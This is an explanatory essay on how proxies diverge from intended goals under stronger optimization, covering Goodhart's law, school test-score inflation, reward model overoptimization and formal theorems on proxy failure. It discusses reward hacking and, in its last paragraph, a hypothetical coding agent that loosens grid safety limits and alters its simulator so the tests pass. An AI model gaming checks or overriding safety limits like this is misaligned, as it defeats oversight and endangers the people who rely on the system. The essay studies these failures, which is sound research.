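# How greater capability and stronger optimization separate proxies from intended goals

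## What proxies are and how greater capability can separate them from goals

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure or write down. A state that judges its schools by test scores, for example, uses the scores as a proxy for learning. Designers of AI systems can seldom specify everything they want, so they train a system to score well on something a computer can calculate, such as points in a game or a prediction of how human judges would rate an answer. This works as long as a higher score brings more of what the designers want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have to ask how long this will remain true as systems become more capable. Economists and education researchers faced the same problem decades earlier.

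Texas high schools are an example with unusually long records. From 1993 the state rated them by the share of tenth-graders who passed exit exams in mathematics, reading and writing. Newspapers printed the ratings, and a school in the lowest category, Low-Performing, faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure. The pass rate was the proxy. The *intended goal*, meaning what the people in charge want, was for students to learn more and do better in later life.

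A proxy and a goal *coincide* over some range of actions and circumstances when doing better on the proxy also does better on the goal. Correlation is a weaker condition. Across a state, the schools with high pass rates may well be the ones that teach best, yet any one of them may be able to raise its rate without teaching anybody anything. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) draw on economic theory for the point that the correlation has to hold at the margin, for the particular actions that schools choose under pressure.

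*Optimization pressure* is how strongly something selects for a high proxy score. In Texas, it rose on a schedule as the pass rate a school needed for an Acceptable rating went from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000. *Capability* is what a system can bring about, including the strategies it can find and carry out. A school's capability includes giving better lessons, but also drilling students on old papers, moving weak students out of the tested group and altering answer sheets. Either pressure or capability can grow without the other. For example, a school may come under severe pressure when it has few ways to respond.

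Deming and colleagues compared year groups within the same school that faced different risks of a given rating, and followed the students to age 25. Students whose year group put the school at risk of a Low-Performing rating scored higher in mathematics, took more mathematics courses, finished four-year college more often and earned about 1% more at 25. Nearly all of the benefit went to students who had arrived with low scores. Under this pressure, the proxy and the goal rose together. In schools close to a higher rating, called Recognized, pressure did not raise scores, and low-scoring students ended up with less education and lower pay, probably because these schools classified low scorers as special-education students, which kept their scores from counting toward the rating. The schools responded differently even though the exam and the kind of student were the same in both cases.

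Even when learning improves, test scores can rise faster. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for individual schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of students, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. More than half of the gain on the state test therefore did not appear on NAEP, though some of the gap may reflect differences in the material covered rather than inflation. For the country as a whole, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that two-year trends on state tests and NAEP correlated at 0.74 to 0.83 between 2009 and 2024, with the state trends about 0.05 standard deviations too high every two years. State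 tests were thus a proxy with a steady upward bias, but they still carried a good deal of information.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The problem is usually named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who gives his own account of its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and turmoil of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for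 control purposes.

Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited observation, without the analysis behind the Lucas critique, a related argument about economic models. "Law" is therefore too strong a word. The remark describes a tendency, without a mechanism or an estimate of how much pressure a regularity can withstand before it breaks down.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had been making a similar point about social statistics since 1969; Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two as independent and puts Campbell first. Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much each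 pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. In another, police forces were under pressure to show a high share of solved crimes. Burglars could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many unsolved burglaries, and some probably confessed to crimes they had not committed. The main damage in Texarkana was to the indicator, while in the police example justice itself got worse. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, which implies that a proxy can match its goal within some range of conditions.

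The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, had used nearly the same words a year earlier. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but more absolute. The evidence from schools supports only a weaker version, since state test scores became worse measures after they became targets but remained usable.

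### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that are conflated under that name. In its basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal *G* but can see only a proxy *M*, so they accept only states of the world in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. Raising *c* makes the selection stronger.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
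|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it | The top scorer in an exam is probably able, and probably also had a lucky day |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy lie where the old relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer match the damage |
| Causal | The decision-maker's own action breaks the link | A builder sites many windmills by measured wind speed, and the windmills slow the wind |
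| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money |

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild in the simplest model, where the error is random noise. In that model, harder selection still improves the result on average, but by less than the proxy indicates. Some of what Goodhart saw may have been regressional failure. A central bank that picks the measure of money with the steadiest record is partly selecting for luck, so the measure would have been somewhat less steady afterward even if nobody had reacted to the target.

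Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone. Causal failure requires the decision-maker to intervene in the world. Adversarial failure involves other people, who can produce any of the other failures for their own ends, so the same act can be classified differently depending on who commits it. A teacher who alters grades that she herself relies on makes her own measure unreliable, which is causal failure. If the authorities judge her by those grades, the failure is adversarial. Jacob and Levitt study the adversarial kind in *Rotten Apples*. They estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurs in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responds strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

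### Three routes by which coincidence ends

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by mechanism. For a system that is growing more capable, it also helps to ask what changed between the time the proxy worked and the time it failed.

One possibility is stricter selection among the same options. A school district choosing from a fixed catalogue of reading programmes for the same pupils may give trial scores little weight or follow them strictly. The more strictly it follows them, the more the chosen programme will owe its selection to factors that raise scores without improving learning.

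The system may instead gain new options. A school might discover that it can exempt weak students from the test by reclassifying them, which can raise the pass rate without any teaching. Pass rates tracked learning across the things schools used to do, but nobody had checked whether they would still do so when schools reclassified students. Similarly, sexual desire was linked to reproduction before contraception, but nothing about that link ensured it would hold afterward.

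Finally, using a system can change the world around it. Before a state attaches consequences to a test, a good score is evidence of broad knowledge. Afterwards, teachers prepare their classes for that test, and the same score from a similar child is weaker evidence. The measured relation between scores and knowledge was accurate at first, but the decision to rely on it made it out of date. In machine learning, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in later is called *distribution shift*. When using the system causes the difference, it is called deployment-induced shift.

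The variants and the routes only partly correspond. Regressional failure comes from harder selection. Extremal failure can come from harder selection or from new options, since either can lead a system into situations where nobody has tested the proxy. Causal and adversarial failures come mostly from changes in the world, although tampering with a score is a new option for whoever learns how to do it. Greater capability can open all of these routes, because a more capable system can search more thoroughly and do more things, and people give it more work. But the routes need different checks. A developer can test for harder selection before release by selecting harder from a fixed set of options. New options are harder to test for, because the developer has to think of them or let the system find them. Some changes in the world appear only after people start using the system and adapting to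 it.

### Why good behaviour leaves the question open

Imagine that one head teacher cares only about learning and another cares only about scores. Ordinary lessons add 5 points to learning and 5 to scores. Thorough lessons add 8 to each. Altering the answer sheets on top of ordinary lessons leaves learning at 5 and lifts scores by 10. While the answer sheets are locked in a cabinet, both heads choose thorough lessons. An inspector could watch them for a decade and learn nothing about which is which, because their behaviour is equally probable on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the inspector's odds don't change. If both heads are given a key to the cabinet, the one who cares about scores alters the answer sheets, while the one who cares about learning continues with thorough lessons.

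A weak AI system is in the same position as the head without a key. If the proxy and the intended goal rank all its available options the same way, its good conduct fits both, and more conduct of the same kind doesn't help an observer tell which one it follows. The observer needs a situation in which the two rankings differ, or other evidence, such as how training shaped the system or what goes on inside it. None of this makes it likely that the system follows the proxy, since a head who cares about learning would have the same spotless record. Weak systems can still be informative, because even a feeble one sometimes faces a choice where the proxy and the goal disagree, and what it does then is evidence. The comparison also assumes that the system has a single objective, when an actual system may have only a bundle of learned habits that resembles one objective in familiar circumstances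 and another elsewhere.

People who call a system "aligned" may therefore mean that it does what its designers want in the circumstances in question (the behavioural sense) or that it pursues what they want (the motivational sense). A system that pursues a proxy is aligned in the behavioural sense as long as the proxy coincides with the intended goal, but even then it may not be aligned in the motivational sense.

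### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Many experiments on proxies in AI use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and reward. The agent takes an action, a program returns a number called the reward, and training makes actions that earned high reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. For a language model, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on human judgements to score answers. Either kind of reward is a proxy whenever it departs from what the designers want, and *reward hacking* means scoring well on a flawed reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Training selects behaviour by its reward, but the trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward. It may pursue the intended goal, or something else that correlated with both during training.

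Researchers also need a way to state how far training has moved a system from where it began. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions over the same outputs. If *Q* is the distribution before training and *P* the one after it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For each output *x*, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that output has become, then averages these logarithms over the new system's outputs. Suppose a model used to give answers A and B equally often and now gives A 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the model had not changed, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model now always gave A.

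KL divergence is a useful measure of optimization pressure because a system cannot select hard for a high score while staying close to its starting distribution. It measures only distance, so a harmless change of tone and a harmful trick can have the same divergence. The divergence is infinite if the new system produces something to which the old one gave zero probability, so a finite divergence describes a change in how often the system uses options it already had, even if it rarely used them before.

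## Choosing harder among the same options

When a school district picks the reading programme with the highest trial score, that programme has usually had some luck, so its score overstates how well it teaches. This happens even if nobody cheats and the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each worth exactly 0, and an estimate of each with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who takes the top option and believes its estimate should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than their 2006 paper reported. For options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raises it from 0.22 to 0.54.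 At that spacing, the decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment grows with the number of options. Among equally good options, the top estimate is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand.

Errors can also change which option is chosen. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates are off by about $2, and five that lose $20 each, whose estimates are off by about $100. One of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten because their estimates vary so much more.

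The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. A system that searches for high values of a proxy tends to select options whose proxy value exceeds their true value, and the more options it searches, the larger the errors it can find. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to exploit the proxy and doesn't represent the difference between the proxy and the goal.

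### When the errors are normal

Let *V* be an option's true value, *X* the error and *U* = *V* + *X* the score. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent and both standard normal. The two are then interchangeable, so an option that scores *u* owes, on average, half of its score to value and half to error. More generally, each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

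The highest of *n* standard normal draws averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for *n* = 10, 100 and 1,000. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score is √2 times these averages, and the top scorer's expected true value is half of its expected score.

| Number of options | Top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
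| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Both the overstatement and the true value more than double between the first row and the last. However many options there are, someone who chooses by score gets about 71% of the value they would get if they could see true values directly, and considering more options never makes them worse off on average. This is a mild form of the regressional failure described in the previous section, in which the link between proxy and goal weakens but does not reverse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the correlation between score and value among the top scorers falls to zero as the selected group gets smaller, but extremely slowly.

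Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. Here that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking the noisier ones more can also change the choice, and could help the decision-maker in the $100 example. The remedy requires knowing how widely the values and the errors vary. Arbital's objection is that a wide enough search will also find the options for which that knowledge is wrong.

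### When the errors have heavy tails

The mild result depends on how rarely a normal error is very large. A distribution's *tail* is the probability of exceeding some high value *x*. The tail is light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential function of *x*, as it does for normal and exponential distributions and for anything with an upper limit. It is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential:

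$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

Lognormal, Pareto and Student's *t* distributions have heavy tails, and so do financial returns. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that reach 4 standard deviations above the mean also reach 5. If the probability of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*³, about half of the draws that reach 4 also reach 5.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, consider a proxy score *U* = *V* + *X*, where the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent, and accept only options that score at least *t*. As *t* rises without limit, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options if two conditions hold. First, the error is subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. This is slightly stronger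 than having a heavy tail. Second, the tail of *V* is lighter than the tail of *X* by more than a linear factor, so that *t*ᵖ · *P*(*V* > *t*) / *P*(*X* > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* above 1.

This happens because of how high totals are most likely to arise. For normal variables, the logarithm of the density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so a total of 6 is far more likely to come from 3 of value and 3 of error than from 6 of either alone. Thomas and Kwa contrast this with densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), where a single 6 is more likely than two 3s because √6 (2.45) is less than 2√3 (3.46). Top scores then come almost entirely from either value or error, and from error if it has the heavier tail.

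Suppose the error's tail falls as 1/*x*³ and *V* is standard normal. An option of value *v* is accepted if its error is at least *t* − *v*, which has probability proportional to 1/(*t* − *v*)³, or roughly (1 + 3*v*/*t*)/*t*³ for large *t*. Good options are therefore only slightly more likely to be accepted than bad ones, and this advantage disappears as *t* grows. The average value of the accepted options is about 3/*t*.

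The table gives more exact figures for an error of this sort, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, and for a normal error with the same variance.

| Minimum score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 |

With a minimum of 100, the value in the heavy-tailed column would be 0.03. Under weak selection, however, the heavy-tailed proxy is better because most of its errors are small. A developer who compared the two proxies by accepting everything above 2 would therefore choose the heavy-tailed one, which fails when selection becomes stronger.

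Thomas and Kwa call the return to average "catastrophic", by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. The term means that selection achieves nothing, and as long as value and error are independent, the expected result cannot be worse than a random pick. They also prove a converse: if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, harder selection can raise true value without limit.

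*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that returns the highest-scoring of *N* candidates when true value has a maximum. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen candidate climbs toward that maximum as *N* grows. With Laplace errors, whose exponential tails are the borderline case, it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who reached similar conclusions by a different method, use "weak Goodhart" for cases where further selection is useless and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it is harmful.

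### Why a KL penalty need not prevent it

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to keep the output close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the starting model's scores have a heavy tail. Altered models can then achieve arbitrarily large increases in average score with arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model.

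The construction makes extremely high-scoring outputs more common, though still rare. If scores follow the Student's *t* distribution from the table, about one output in a trillion scores above 10,000. Raising that to one in a thousand, while leaving the rest of the distribution otherwise alone, raises the average score by 15 at a divergence of only 0.02. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also raises the average by 15, at a divergence of 0.0003. If the scores were normal with the same variance, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most 0.35.

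The altered model behaves as before 999 times in a thousand. If true value has a light tail, the remaining outputs cannot change the average true value much, while the average score rises sharply. This part of the argument does not require error and value to be independent.

The theorem shows only that such models exist. Training may never find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, in which case true value could still rise. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed and unbounded, then the optimal model's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

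### When the error depends on the value

Reviewers of Thomas and Kwa's work objected that errors in a proxy seldom behave like independent noise. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may still misjudge one that contains skilful manipulation, and that error comes from the proposal's content. Thomas and Kwa had already called independence a strong assumption, noting that ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge, whereas a formal proof can be both excellent and easy to check. They replied that other researchers had already shown how a proxy can fail when it conflicts with the goal, and that they wanted to show it can fail even without such a conflict. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves open how often real errors are close enough to independent for the theorem to apply. In a later post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*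 (2024), they describe independence as "the weakest part" of the earlier work and do not rely on it.

Once error can depend on true value, light tails no longer guarantee that harder selection will keep raising true value. Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which true value is standard normal. Errors are normal with variance 4 for options worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This proxy is more accurate than one with the same noise for every option, but it does worse under hard selection. Among options that score 10, those worth between −1 and 1 with a large error are far more common than those truly worth 10, so nearly all the top scorers are unremarkable. Kwa and colleagues say the top scorers' expected true value approaches 0 as selection gets harder. The limit should be 1, because the noisy options worth nearly 1 need the least error to score highly. Either way, expected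 true value stops rising, whereas with equal noise for every option it would rise without limit.

The result can also be worse than a random choice. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst options, using the proxy to choose from enough candidates selects the worst options, much as in the example of the $100 errors. In one simulation that failed this way, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if true value has no lower limit, the expected harm can be unlimited, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value.

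### What the scores of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so it did not offer the large gain in reward at little divergence that their theorem describes.

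These are tails of scores, which people can observe without knowing an option's true value. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. Earlier experiments had also found that true quality fell as optimization against a reward model continued, which could not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on that value.

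Later measurements support that suspicion. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored answers to mathematics and programming problems with six recent reward models. Since a computer can check these answers, they could compare the scores of correct and incorrect ones, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but incorrect answers had the larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest score among many answers will then eventually belong to an incorrect one. With means *μ* and standard deviations *σ* for correct (*c*) and wrong (*w*) answers, the crossover comes at roughly

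$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 7 answers if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2, but at about 3,000 if it is 1.5. The condition for an eventual decline can therefore hold widely even if the decline would start only after more answers than a developer would sample. With one of the six reward models, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers per problem, although it had fallen sharply on a subset of problems.

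Gui and colleagues directly measured the true quality of top-scoring answers for 13 reward models on five kinds of task. Answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. So in most of these tests, the proxy was still a useful guide near the top of its range. But each test used 32 answers per prompt, which gives little information about scores rarer than one in 32. A defect confined to the top thousandth of scores would affect about 3% of choices of the best-scoring answer from 32, but more than 99% of choices from 5,000.

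## How new options separate a proxy from its goal

Taller people tend to be better at basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would have struggled to play because the pituitary disorder that made him so tall also left him needing leg braces to walk. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) uses Wadlow to illustrate extremal failure, where the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme values. The previous section's measurements of reward models used answers that language models already gave fairly often. A more capable system can reach options that such samples don't contain.

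Extremal failure can occur when the proxy is too simple a summary of a relation that holds everywhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the length of an answer as an example. Suppose an answer of *L* hundred words has a quality of 10*L* − *L*², and the training data contain only answers of up to 200 words. Over that range quality rises from 0 to 16, and a straight line fits it closely. At 1,000 words the line predicts about 80, but the true quality is 0. In other cases the relation changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. A more flexible formula might have corrected the estimate for long answers, but data from within the boundary layer would not show how wind speed varies above it, however much was collected.

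Garrabrant also describes a case where harder selection alone is enough to separate the proxy from the goal. Suppose the proxy *U* and the goal *V* are standard normal variables with a correlation of, say, 0.8, and only points within a circle of radius 5 are physically possible. Among points with *U* = 3, *V* averages 2.4. The average peaks at about 2.7 near *U* = 3.7, then drops to 2.0 at *U* = 4.5 and to 0 at *U* = 5, where the only possible point has *V* = 0. Drawing points at random and keeping the one with the highest *U* takes around 20,000 draws to reach 3.7 and more than 100 million to reach 4.5. So someone using a weak search would see only that the proxy works, and the correlation over all possible points would still be about 0.8. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this with the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and consider extremal failure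 harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

### When the proxy leaves something out

None of this shows that the extremes of a proxy have to be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, look for conditions under which they must be. In their model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Utility, the true value of a state, rises with every feature. So does the amount of resources a state requires, and only states within a fixed resource limit are feasible, so the features can't all be high at once. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it includes fewer than *L* of them. Utility, resource use and the proxy are all continuous functions. The system changes the world until the proxy is as high as any feasible state allows.

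Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose some omitted feature were still above its lower bound. Reducing it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. The system could use them to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state did not have the highest possible proxy value.

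The omitted features use resources that could instead raise the proxy, so the result does not require the system to be hostile toward them. It also holds for every search method, because the proof concerns only the final state.

The assumption that cost rises with every feature is stronger than it looks, because it rules out omitted features that take no resources to maintain or that help produce what the proxy counts. A factory manager who cares only about output will still look after the machinery, and will look after the workers' health as long as the factory needs them. The theorem does not apply to such features while they are useful. If the manager gains the option of replacing the workers, their health no longer contributes to output, so greater capability can bring a situation closer to the theorem's assumptions.

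Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose that none of the four values can fall below 0, that their squares can add up to at most 100, and that the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, utility can climb to 20, with all four at 5. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, so utility is 14.1. If the designers had also included diversity in the proxy, the final utility would have been 17.3, which is higher than at the start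 even though that proxy still omits well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, compactness, to prove that harm is guaranteed. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of all states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that either exceed the cost limit or are worth less than *u*. Given some technical conditions, compactness holds, for example, if each feature's contribution to utility per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

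If the set of states with utility at least *u* is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy value. Lowering an omitted feature slightly to raise an included one increases the proxy value further, so a system that maximizes the proxy must end up outside the set, with utility below *u*. This holds for any *u*, so the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough to allow the exchange. The converse has also been proved, that without compactness the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

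### Whether people end up worse off than they started

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests this condition on an example with two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the feasible states are those with

$$2^x+2^y\le 20,\qquad x\ge 0,\quad y\ge 0.$$

The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy is *x* alone and the world starts at (3, 3). The table shows a system that gives up *y* only when it has to.

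| *x* | *y* | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the system uses spare resources, and utility rises with the proxy. Then each further gain in *x* reduces *y* by more than the one before, until the last quarter of a unit reduces *y* by two units. If the system starts at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it reaches the same final state, but utility has risen from 4.

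The example satisfies compactness from either starting point, so compactness is too weak a condition to determine whether proxy optimization will make people worse off than they were. The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and here a lower bound of 0 prevents harm to anyone who starts at (2, 2).

Neth also finds the compactness condition too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. For a low enough *u*, every feasible state has utility of at least *u*, and the set of feasible states has no limit in the direction of low feature values. Replacing *x* + *y* with an S-shaped function of *x* + *y* that stays between 0 and 1 would violate compactness, but the new function ranks all the states in the same order, and the system starting from (3, 3) still makes things worse.

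Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible utility has some omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimization of the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, so under this condition it cannot reach the highest utility. *Actual Balance* is stronger and holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Full optimization then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from both starting points but Actual Balance only from (3, 3), because the best state with *y* at 0 is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3) but not less than that of the other starting point.

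Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the omitted feature reaches its minimum, and the condition adds that this is worse than the present. The condition is useful because it identifies what someone would have to check in a real case, which is whether people already have enough of something that no gain in the measured features could make up for losing it. Neth argues that the condition is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. If an academic department maximizes its number of publications, no quantity of papers would compensate for their having no significance, but the condition would probably fail if the omitted feature were a minor convenience.

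Neth also calculates that optimizing *x* leaves true utility 2.40 lower than in the best possible state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.40 in utility to measure *y* and maximize true utility instead. Compared with the starting state, optimizing *x* lowers true utility by 1.75 if the start is (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 if the start is (2, 2).

Greater capability could have two opposite effects in this example. It could lower the bound on *y*, if that bound represents what the system is able to do. A system that cannot push *y* below 2 stops in the third row of the table, with utility back at 6, while one that can push it to −10 ends with a utility of about −5.7. But a more capable system may also create resources. If the limit of 20 rose to 100 while *y* still could not go below 0, the system would end with *x* at 6.63. That is better than the original 6 but far below the 11.3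 that the larger resources would allow. More resources can make up for the loss of *y* only if the features are interchangeable. If utility were *x* times *y*, the final state would be worth 0 however large the resources were.

Minimizing a feature the proxy omits can even be the right choice. Neth gives a case in which *x* + *y* can be at most 5, utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much of the limit as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much utility, so allocating all 5 units to *y* maximizes both the proxy and utility.

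### Proxies that include everything but get some of it wrong

Even a proxy that includes every relevant feature can weigh those features wrongly, as Neth points out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine what can go wrong when a proxy is accurate almost everywhere. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever more strongly brings the true value down to the lowest level of any state.

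In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each worth at least 0 and less than 1, and training guarantees only that the proxy gives the right value for at least a certain share of them. Unless the guarantee is strict enough to rule out even one mistake, some catastrophic proxy satisfies it. Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Three of the four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, is worth 0. A proxy that is right about the first three but gives the collision a value of 1 is catastrophic. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a catastrophic proxy could be right about all but one of them.

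This result shows that such proxies exist, but training may be unlikely to produce them. If one of the four settings, chosen at random, received a random value between 0 and 1, the collision would rank highest only one time in 40. Cross and colleagues also construct catastrophic proxies that respond to every feature, but they describe these proxies as not particularly natural.

Random mistakes are more dangerous in larger worlds. Suppose 1% of the values for the million settings are wrong, and each wrong value is a random number between 0 and 1. The highest of these roughly 10,000 wrong values is almost certain to be above 0.99. If no setting is truly worth that much, the agent chooses a setting whose value is wrong, which is in effect a random setting. The result then depends on how good a random state of the world is, and a random configuration of a railway or an electricity grid is probably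 much worse than the one people have arranged.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a theory on this comparison. It studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Such objectives let a system find methods that its designers don't know, but they also reward methods that the designers would reject. In one example, a highly capable coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective counts power cuts and passed simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a risk of a much larger blackout.

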